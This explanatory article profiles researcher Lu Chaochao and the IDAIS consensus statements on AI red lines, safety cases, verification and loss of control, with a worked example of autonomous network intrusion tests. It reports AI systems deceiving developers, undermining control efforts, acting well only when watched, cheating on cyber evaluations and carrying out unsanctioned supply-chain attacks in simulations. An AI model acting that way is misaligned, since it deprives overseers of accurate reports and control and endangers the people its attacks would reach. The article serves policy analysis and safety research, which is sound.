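# Lu Chaochao and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

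## Who Lu Chaochao is and which dialogues he took part in

Lu Chaochao (陆超超), who publishes in English as Chaochao Lu, is a machine-learning researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute in China. He works on causality and AI safety. He signed joint statements at two meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the third in Venice in September 2024 and the fourth in Shanghai in July 2025. At these meetings, Chinese, Western and other scientists and governance experts try to agree on the gravest risks of AI and on what governments and developers should do about them. The series began in October 2023 and held its fifth meeting in April 2026.

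### Lu and his laboratory

Lu studied software engineering at Nanjing University, then took a master's degree at the Chinese University of Hong Kong under Xiaoou Tang, the founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime. He earned his doctorate through a joint programme between Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. The University of Cambridge lists his supervisors as Zoubin Ghahramani and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato at Cambridge, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Michael Hirsch on the German side. On his Max Planck student page, Lu wrote that he aimed to combine causality with deep learning and Bayesian nonparametrics (statistical models that can grow more complex as data come in) and apply the combination to large problems in computer vision.

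Causality has remained central to his work. Most machine learning finds statistical dependencies. A model trained on enough barometer readings will forecast rain well, for example, but may not capture the fact that pushing the needle down by hand won't cause a storm. In *Towards Causal Machine Learning*, the statement of interests on his homepage, Lu argues that this reliance on statistics limits where the methods apply, and that models of the underlying causes hold up better when real-world data change. According to dblp, a computer science bibliography, he co-wrote two papers in 2024 that applied these ideas to large models. One was a test of causal reasoning in models that handle images and text. The other was a broad assessment of such models' trustworthiness, generalisation and causal reasoning, with several dozen authors. Lu is listed first on the second paper, but its authors appear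 in alphabetical order of given name. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a four-author paper with Lu listed last, also deals with causality. It examines whether, when a model crops and zooms into a picture while reasoning about it, the content of the crop has any causal effect on the model's answer.

The Singapore Conference on AI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), a short biography for an AI safety meeting in April 2025, gives his title at the laboratory as "Lead of Safe AI". The dialogues' organisers list him only as a research scientist, before and after that date.

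The laboratory is one of China's "New R&D Institutes", according to the *Profile* by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. Large technology companies drive AI development in the United States, but in China state-backed institutes like this one also do leading work in the field, and increasingly work on its governance. Zhou Bowen, previously chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then head of AI research at the online retailer JD.com, became director in July 2024. He favours building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and also wants more of the field's money to go to safety. The laboratory's principle for balancing the two, the AI-45° Law, is that safety and capability should advance at the same pace over the long run. Its researchers publish tests of how well language models resist attack and whether they help with dangerous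 tasks such as making weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory also leads work on Chinese technical standards for language models.

On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue closed, representatives of the laboratory joined Tsinghua University and two other Chinese research bodies on stage to release a framework of safety commitments for China's AI industry, as IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reported. Lu's employer is a public institute, not a company or a university department. It builds advanced models, tests them and helps write the rules, which makes the presence of its staff among the signatories of some interest.

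### How a dialogue works

Four people started the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. They convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, a few weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation were partners.

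Lu was not among the 19 signatories of the text from that first meeting, which is attached to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories asked governments to register every model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier developers (those building the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). They also wanted red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have or show, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

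The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, now runs the series. In September 2024, the trade news site IT-Online still described the forum as a FAR.AI project. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's IDAIS page, but people from AI companies take part in the dialogues. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Venice statement, and Zhu Yibo of its competitor Stepfun signed the Shanghai statement.

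A dialogue lasts two to four days. Invited scientists and governance experts meet in private, draft and sign a consensus statement, which they publish with a list of signatories, and present it to people who could act on it. The Beijing meeting of March 2024 lasted two days. On the first, participants compared research agendas and possible forms of regulation and agreed on a statement about red lines. On the second, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS (2025). The organisers wrote that account themselves and named no official, so it is weak evidence of how the officials reacted.

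The Venice sessions covered early-warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, international governance, and verification (ways for outsiders to check what a developer or a state claims about its AI). They formed the basis of a statement on safety as a global public good. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), policymakers arrived on the second day and the scientists presented the statement to them directly. The Shanghai group, whose statement dealt with deception by AI systems and the risk of losing control of them, also went on to meet senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

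### What a statement can bind anyone to

The dialogues are an example of what diplomats call Track II, in which people with knowledge and connections, but no mandate to negotiate, talk to each other when their governments find it hard to. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in Noema, compares them to the Pugwash Conferences, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. At those conferences, physicists from both Cold War blocs worked through problems of arms control. Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue. The comparison is flattering, but it also shows the dialogues' limits, since Pugwash could prepare the ground for treaties that only governments could conclude.

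An IDAIS statement has no legal force, and no state is a party to it. It does not oblige developers to set aside a third of their research budgets, as 19 people at Ditchley Park thought they should. A signature also does not commit the signatory's employer, though the organisers print the employer's name beside it. A related document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), makes this convention explicit. It lists research priorities from the Singapore meeting of April 2025, and dblp includes Lu among its authors. It says that contributors speak in their individual capacities and do not necessarily reflect the views of their organisations. Lu's IDAIS signatures are best read the same way, as his own commitments rather than those of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where he works.

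Governments often bind themselves to little more. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Unlike scientists, though, governments can go further if they choose. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the start of a dialogue on AI between Washington and Beijing that September, the month Xi Jinping visited the White House. Hendrycks had signed the Shanghai statement the year before. Scientists' meetings can supply such talks with shared vocabulary, worked-out proposals and people who already know one another. One stated purpose of the first dialogue was to inform intergovernmental processes, but how far this has happened is hard to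 measure from outside.

### Lu's record

| Dialogue | Date | Place | Hosts or partners | Lu a listed signatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | No |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Not named by the organisers | No |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Yes |
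| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Unknown |

Sources differ on the dates of two meetings. IDAIS dates the Oxford meeting to 31 October, the day the press release came out. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives 18–20 October, which fits the release's reference to an event "earlier this month". For Venice, IT-Online gives 6–8 September, which better fits the organisers' description of a three-day event.

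None of the 24 signatories at Beijing came from Lu's institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, although Chinese industry and research were well represented, with people from ByteDance, Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Six months later, in Venice, Lu and his colleague Yang Chao were two of the 31 signatories. At Shanghai there were 32, and the laboratory's two signatories were Lu and Fu Jie. Lu is the only member of the laboratory to have signed twice. Eighteen people signed at both Venice and Shanghai, and only five of them are based in China: Lu, Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist He Tianxing.

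A second roster, at FAR.AI, labels each person with the meetings at which they signed, and it lists only Venice for Lu. This is not evidence that he was absent from Shanghai. Fu Ying is the only person on the roster with a Shanghai label, and even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose presence led the organisers' announcement of that meeting, has none, so most of the labels evidently date from before July 2025. The roster also marks Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song as Venice signatories, though neither is on the list that the organisers publish with the Venice statement. Small errors like these are a reason to compare the two lists, and both include Lu as a Venice signatory.

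A signature shows that someone was willing to support a text publicly, but not that they attended in person or helped draft it. Bengio signed the Shanghai statement after taking part remotely, as Gu Yu 古雨 (2025) reported in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed the Venice statement, but the organisers say she joined on the second day, after the discussions that produced it. Lu probably travelled to Venice, and he is even more likely to have attended the Shanghai meeting, which his own laboratory hosted in his own city. The lists of signatories alone don't prove that he attended either meeting, or show which sentences he argued for.

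A missing name does not prove that a person stayed away, either. The organisers name Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, among the prominent people at the Shanghai meeting. Two of his researchers signed, but he did not, and the organisers do not explain why. He may have preferred not to commit the institution, or he may have attended only part of the event. Lu could therefore have been at the Beijing meeting even though he is not on its list, but there is no evidence that he was, so the reasonable course is to leave Beijing out of his record.

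It is not known whether Lu took part in the London dialogue. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) gives the dates, the venue and the full text of a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) identifies the four founders as signatories, along with "numerous other prominent AI researchers", who may or may not have included Lu.

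## The 2024 statements on red lines and safety assurance

The statement Lu signed in Venice builds on the one agreed in Beijing in March 2024, which set out five red lines. In Venice, the participants worked on how to enforce them: who has to show that a system will not cross them, to whom, and when.

### The Beijing red lines

FAR.AI's announcement of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as co-host, a detail missing from the organisers' later summary. The participants offered their red lines as a way for countries to coordinate. They did not mean the list to be complete, and they expected later dialogues to add to it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains these five:

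| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the wording forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability | An ability |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | An act |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions | An act |
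| Cyberattacks | Be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An ability |
| Deception | Be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | An ability |

The red lines differ in whether an ability alone is enough to cross them. A system that could copy itself without permission has crossed the replication line even if it never does so, whereas one that could seize power has crossed the power-seeking line only if it tries. The weapons line is less clear-cut, but a model that could explain how to make nerve gas and reliably refuses has not increased anyone's ability to make it.

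Regulators can test for an ability before a system goes on sale. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, released RepliBench, a set of tests for early signs of self-replication. Conduct is harder to check in advance, because testers have to guess which situations would lead the system to misbehave. But a ban on an ability also covers much more than a ban on conduct. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cited the Beijing statement, noted that red lines can govern harmful uses of AI by people as well as harmful behaviour by the systems. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks takes no account of the user's purpose, so it could prohibit a model that a company uses to test its own defences.

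The replication line requires human approval *and* assistance, so a laboratory would breach it if it approved a fully automated project to build a stronger model and then gave it no further help. The other four lines depend on the deception line, because a clean test result on replication or cyberattacks is weak evidence if the model can hide its abilities from the people testing it.

The signatories also proposed ways to keep AI systems from crossing the red lines. Governments would register large training runs and, as the Oxford signatories had asked, powerful models. This would let them see the most advanced AI on their territory and stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and a country would have access to global markets only if its rules passed an international audit. In the longer run, multilateral institutions with enforcement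 powers would govern the development of artificial general intelligence and share its benefits.

Developers would have to show convincingly, through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a red line. The signatories wanted testing methods for the red lines in place before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing one. They also repeated the Oxford call for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, addressing it to both developers and government funders.

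### Why Venice calls safety a "global public good"

FAR.AI's report on Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, describes the meeting as focused on mechanisms for enforcing the Beijing lines. The resulting text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), opens with the broader argument that people could lose control of advanced AI or use it maliciously, that the damage could reach all of humanity, and that the science needed to control such systems does not yet exist. The signatories argued that because the risks are global, states should recognise AI safety as a global public good and govern the risks together.

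In economics, a public good is something, such as clean air, that everyone can enjoy without using it up and that nobody can keep from others. Such goods tend to be in short supply because each party would rather let the others pay. The Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023), had already applied the phrase to AI safety to support public and private investment and the wide sharing of advances. The Venice statement used it to support the case for new international institutions.

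A few willing countries can do some safety research for everyone, because once a laboratory publishes a good method for catching deceptive models, every other laboratory can use it. Preventing a catastrophe this way is harder, since one reckless developer can undo everyone else's precautions. Prevention therefore calls for agreements between states, including states that distrust each other.

The signatories therefore asked governments to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from their competition over capabilities. This separation is difficult because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and perhaps a better weapon. Testing and verification are easier to share without helping a competitor, and the Venice signatories wanted much of the new research to focus on verification.

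### Emergency preparedness

Each state would first empower an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its borders. These national authorities would work out a global contingency plan together. An international body would convene them and see that states adopted a minimum set of measures: registration of models, disclosure by developers, and tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. Experts and authorities would organise incident reporting and keep the list of approved practices up to date.

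The signatories wanted these measures in place regardless of when advanced AI arrives. This is a sensible approach because governments that disagree about timing can still support the agreement. Over time, the international body could also set standards for verification and use market access to reward compliance. The signatories saw it as a first step towards a regime that would prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe. They did not say where the body would be based, who would fund it or how it would make decisions.

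### Safety assurance

The second proposal turns the burden of proof in the Beijing statement into a procedure. A frontier developer would have to demonstrate to its domestic authorities that the systems it develops or deploys will not cross red lines "such as" the Beijing ones. The signatories used the Beijing list as an example and left it open to change.

How much evidence of safety a developer must provide depends on early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Limited testing is enough below these thresholds, but above them the developer must submit a high-confidence safety case before deployment. The AI Security Institute defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write them. The Venice signatories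 thought testing alone was not enough because it gives only a coarse picture of a model. For sufficiently advanced systems, the safety case should also cover the developer's organisation, including its incentives and who is accountable for mistakes.

Independent auditors would examine models before deployment, with enough access to staff, systems and records to verify the developer's claims. For models above the thresholds, states could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. After release, developers and governments would monitor models through automated assessments of their behaviour, shared incident databases and reports of AI being added to critical systems. Automatic checks could shut a model down if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover. States could also give AI engineers a personal duty to protect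 the public, like the one doctors and lawyers have.

Two versions of the text are in circulation, with different standards of proof. The copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The version printed in Noema requires the developer to show a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner". The AGORA wording is more demanding because it requires numbers and scientists' agreement. It is unclear which version is later.

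### Verification and its funding

Both the authority that receives a safety case and any foreign government that has to rely on it need a way to check it. The signatories proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, financed by states, philanthropists and companies. The two versions also differ on the funds' eventual size, which is a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development in the AGORA copy and a third in the Noema text.

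Much of the money would go to methods that confirm a claim without exposing secrets, because developers do not want to hand over their models and governments do not want a competitor's inspectors in their data centres. A good method might prove that a particular model got the reported score on a particular test, while revealing nothing else. States would first use such methods to check developers' test results and safeguards, and later to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories listed independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible tools. They pointed out that trusted verification had allowed states to reach agreements before, despite political tension.

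### The cyberattack line: a worked example

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a result that can serve as a test of both statements. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, it reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network, called Zero Energy, imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it had no weak route for models to find.

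*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions differed from those of a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, but no login credentials, so they started much like an intruder who already has a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to navigate but also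 fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, and the institute regards the result as a minimum estimate of what they can do.

Whether this crosses the Beijing line depends on interpretation, and the answer here is analysis, not a finding of the institute. The line forbids an ability, so a test can count as evidence even if no one has been harmed. The models also worked autonomously, since the testers gave them only a broad goal. The disabled safeguards matter only if "AI system" means the finished product, including its filters and user vetting. If it means the model, one that usually refuses such requests still has the ability.

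Harm is harder to establish, because the line covers attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and a simulated attack causes no real losses. The models got in, but the test could not show whether they would have escaped detection, kept their access or done damage on a live network. Still, an attacker who controls a research firm's network would need to do little more to cause it large losses. Chen Xiyu 陈玺宇 (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, even likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks. The better reading is that GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, has the forbidden ability, though the step from access to harm is an inference.

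Unlike the Beijing line, which is based on damage, OpenAI's threshold is based on the difficulty of the attack. OpenAI's account of critical cyber capabilities defines a model as "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and the institute said its own results supported that rating. A weaker model that could rob hundreds of badly defended firms might cross the Beijing line long before it reached OpenAI's threshold. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had already completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

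Under the Venice framework, a government could act before settling any of this. An early-warning threshold applies as soon as a model *may* come close to a red line, and GPT-6.2 Astra is past any sensible threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI would have to give the American authorities a safety case before releasing the model, because a developer's duty is to its own government. The British result would count with them only if the two countries recognised each other's assessments, as the signatories hoped states would. The institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November, and the institute published its report two weeks later.

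In November 2024, the AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it lacks offensive cyber capabilities. OpenAI could no longer make that argument. It would have to show, with numbers, that its safeguards prevent malicious users from exploiting those capabilities, in both the public version and the more permissive one it offers to approved security professionals. It would also have to address two unfavorable findings on the institute's list of publications. In February 2026, the institute described an automated technique that defeats the best-defended systems. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so OpenAI would also have to show that the model will not attack anyone on its own initiative.

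Even a convincing case of this sort would not satisfy the Beijing line read literally, because safeguards limit what people can do with a model, while the line forbids the ability itself. On that reading, OpenAI would have to remove the ability or withdraw the model, and defenders would lose a useful tool. The Venice demand that a system "will not cross" a red line does not resolve this, since what counts as crossing depends on how the line is defined. A workable rule would have to specify whether it covers the model alone or the product with its safeguards.

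### Objections

Critics can fairly call the lines vague. "Unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" all leave room for argument, and the Venice text gives no figures for its early-warning thresholds. The signatories admitted that scientists still had to agree on the risks and the lines. The thresholds help because a regulator can act on a warning sign without first deciding exactly where the line is. But someone still has to choose the numbers, and a model's measured ability depends on how the test is run. The British institute has found that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power, and it noted even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

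Timing makes this worse. The Beijing signatories wanted good tests before the danger arrived. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but both Astra models beat it on its first use.

Another objection is that nobody can enforce the lines. The Venice signatories answered that states should require testing and audits, and could make access to their markets depend on compliance. Restricting market access could work against a small country, but it is much less likely to work against the United States or China, whose markets are huge and whose companies build most of the leading models. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the conveners, said after Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements in drawing up policy, but he was praising his own project and gave no examples. Governments evidently had still not agreed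 on red lines by 30 November 2026, the day before the institute published its result, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told parliament that countries must quickly do so.

The most difficult objection is that a country holding its developers to strict safety cases may fall behind one that does not, and that a secret project could ignore the rules entirely. The Venice statement proposes verification, so that no state has to trust another's claims. This is the right kind of answer, but in 2024 verification was still a research programme, and the signatories expected checks between states to come later than checks on developers.

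It also fits poorly with open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. According to the AI Security Institute, these trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to have attack capabilities like those of the Astra models by 2027. The dialogues' 2026 London statement, as summarised by Tsinghua University, warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

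Unlike the Oxford statement, the Venice text does not mention open models, and its monitoring and automatic shutdown depend on the developer still controlling the system. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so the safety case before release would be the only real check.

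## The 2025 Shanghai statement and what followed

The Beijing and Venice signatories wrote mostly about what AI systems might do in the future. In July 2025, after a four-day dialogue that Lu's laboratory co-hosted, the Shanghai signatories wrote that some of this was already happening. Their central claim, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, was that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says that this sentence suggests greater urgency, though much of the rest echoes earlier statements. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.

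### From catastrophe in general to deception

Comparing the two Chinese meetings, Gu wrote that the Beijing signatories wanted industry to put a *jinguzhou* on AI, mainly to prevent misuse. The word refers to the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband when he misbehaves. The Shanghai group focused on alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend) and on keeping humans in control. Malicious use remained in its statement as a second danger.

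One of the five Beijing red lines prohibited deception, and the other four depended on that one. By 2025 the participants considered deception serious enough to devote a whole dialogue to it.

Proving that an AI system has the "capability" to deceive its developers takes different evidence from proving that it has the "propensity" to do so. A system has the capability if it can deceive them under some conditions, so one clear case is enough. Propensity is a tendency to deceive them without instructions, so proving it takes some idea of how often and when this happens. The signatories supported their claim with examples and case studies of AI systems working against their developers. These are good evidence of capability but weaker evidence of propensity, although the claim is easier to defend because it covers only "some" systems. The larger warning, that systems more intelligent than people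 could escape control, is an extrapolation from these cases. Gu describes that step with the verb 推测, which means to infer or conjecture.

### The three demands, compared with Venice

Safety assurance changed least between the Venice and Shanghai statements. The Venice signatories had already asked for safety cases, independent audits and monitoring after release. The Shanghai group wanted governments to require rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find out how it fails), and monitoring before and after release.

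The new requirement is monitoring before release, which makes sense if the model itself may cause harm. Developers use new models for their own research and programming, so a model that quietly undermines safety work can do damage even if it is never released. But requiring developers to monitor their models does little good unless someone also checks that the monitoring works.

The red lines changed more. Three of the five Beijing lines prohibited abilities, whereas the Shanghai signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" around actions that AI must never take, which Concordia AI describes as behavioural. Under a rule about behaviour, a company could keep a model that can break into networks and use it to test the company's own defences, as long as the model never attacked anyone else. The Beijing line on cyberattacks, read literally, would have prohibited that model.

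But the change is hard to reconcile with the signatories' own evidence. Conduct was already harder to test in advance than ability, and a model that behaves well only when it believes it is being watched will pass the test and cross the line later. This is why the word "verifiable" matters so much. At Venice, the signatories had proposed an international body that would begin by bringing national authorities together and could set standards for verification later, but in Shanghai they made standards and verification the body's stated purpose.

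Scientists could do some of the groundwork without waiting for such a body. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that researchers in China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere should jointly work out which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before deployment, and how outsiders can check a system without seeing its weights or a company's trade secrets. Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to take all the politics out of the technology, because someone has to decide where the red lines go and where the test data come from, and a government that distrusts those choices has little reason to trust the result.

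Safe-by-design research is the newest demand. Much of the research the Venice signatories wanted to fund would check systems that developers had already built. The Shanghai group also wanted research into systems that are safe from the start.

Some programming languages are "memory-safe": they prevent a whole class of security flaws even when the programmer is careless. Nobody has an equivalent for large language models, because developers train a model's behaviour rather than write it line by line. Lu's laboratory has started on one part of the problem. At the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the dialogue closed, it announced SafeWork-V1, a project exploring formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) for code that AI agents write. Such a proof can make the code trustworthy, but it doesn't establish whether the agent that wrote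 it would try to mislead anyone.

### London and the turn to attackers

Nine months later, the series changed subject again. At the Royal Society in London, from 17 to 19 April 2026, the participants wrote a statement about people who use AI to attack others, and reduced loss of control to a warning near the end. They argued that AI lets more people cause harm and lets them cause more of it, and that AI agents add speed and scale. Tsinghua AIR published the full statement in Chinese and English.

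The signatories' most specific prediction was that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, or by about April 2027. They defined non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. They thought some damage was already likely because preparations had fallen behind, but that urgent action could still prevent society-wide damage.

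The British tests of December 2026 support this forecast's claim about ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated network. They are weaker evidence about access, because the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. Access depends largely on how well those safeguards hold and how soon open models catch up.

Several of the measures are more concrete than anything in the Venice text. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. The signatories wanted a legal compact to set these thresholds because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. A delay would give defenders time to find and repair flaws. This matters most for open-weight models, which the Venice text had left out.

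Validated defenders would get early access to new models. Developers would verify who was using the models most capable of attack and watch for misuse, while protecting users' privacy. The signatories also asked governments to harden critical infrastructure, share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders, and fund work to modernise old systems and move code to memory-safe languages.

The signatories expected the same pattern in biology, but at a slower pace. They wrote that within two years frontier systems had gone from performing well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, generating protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Controlled studies had found that the systems gave substantially more help with virology protocols than the internet alone. But results on paper don't translate directly into results in the laboratory, and the signatories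 claimed only that, as of mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with "some steps" of laboratory work.

They called existing safeguards fragile and said that users routinely bypass them, particularly on open-weight models. For those models they recommended filtering the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. This is close in spirit to safe-by-design, since a model cannot pass on what it never learned, but the signatories did not regard it as a lasting solution. They also asked for:

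- oversight in tiers, like the biosafety levels that laboratories use, with early access for the authorities to systems that may pose high risks
- mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, coordinated between countries
- investment in detecting and containing biological attacks, especially in regions with weak biosecurity

Under the statement, each leading country would develop its own capacity to test frontier models, and the signatories named the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. The statement contains no red lines and proposes no new international body to verify them. This programme is more modest than the Shanghai statement's and probably easier to start. A criminal group that can shut down a power grid threatens both countries, and either government can protect its own grid without trusting the other. Global red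 lines would require both governments to restrain their own developers and accept outside checks. However, if countries test separately, two of them may reach different conclusions about the same model and have no agreed way to resolve the disagreement.

The closing appeal is less careful than the recommendations. In English, the signatories wrote of "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", but the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Both sets of figures are best read as rhetoric, since the statement includes no calculation for either.

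### What governments have done

In July 2025, China's World AI Conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with several measures similar to those that participants in the dialogues had called for, including risk assessments, emergency responses, international sharing of information about threats, and platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise. Concordia AI pointed out that the plan came from the conference and not directly from the central government, and that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out. The Shanghai statement is unlikely to have influenced the plan, because the conference began the day after the dialogue ended and its organisers had presumably drafted the plan by then.

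The Chinese bodies at the conference relied on promises for safety assurance. Twenty-two companies had signed the industry commitments they released there, up from 17 the previous December. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for safety and to better assess how people could abuse them in high-risk settings. They had begun to publish how they do this, but Concordia AI found the accounts fairly generic. A Venice-style safety case would give a regulator much more to examine.

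Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively to be based in Shanghai, at the same conference. Its initially announced goals were to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate governance. A year later, the World AI Cooperation Organization launched in Shanghai. Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference there and, according to ICT4Peace (2026), presented the organisation as one of the commitments behind four principles: openness, security and human control, inclusivity, and global solidarity. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand among the attendees.

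Like the body the Shanghai signatories wanted, the new organisation is international and concerned with governance. But its announced goals put development first, and none mentions red lines or verification. Countries that need computing power and training may find it useful. To do what the scientists asked, it would also need a mandate to check claims about frontier models, most of which come from the United States and China.

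Xi's speech at the 2026 conference came closer to the dialogues' concerns. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. A contributor to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, said this was Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubted that Xi meant the same thing by the term as international safety researchers do.

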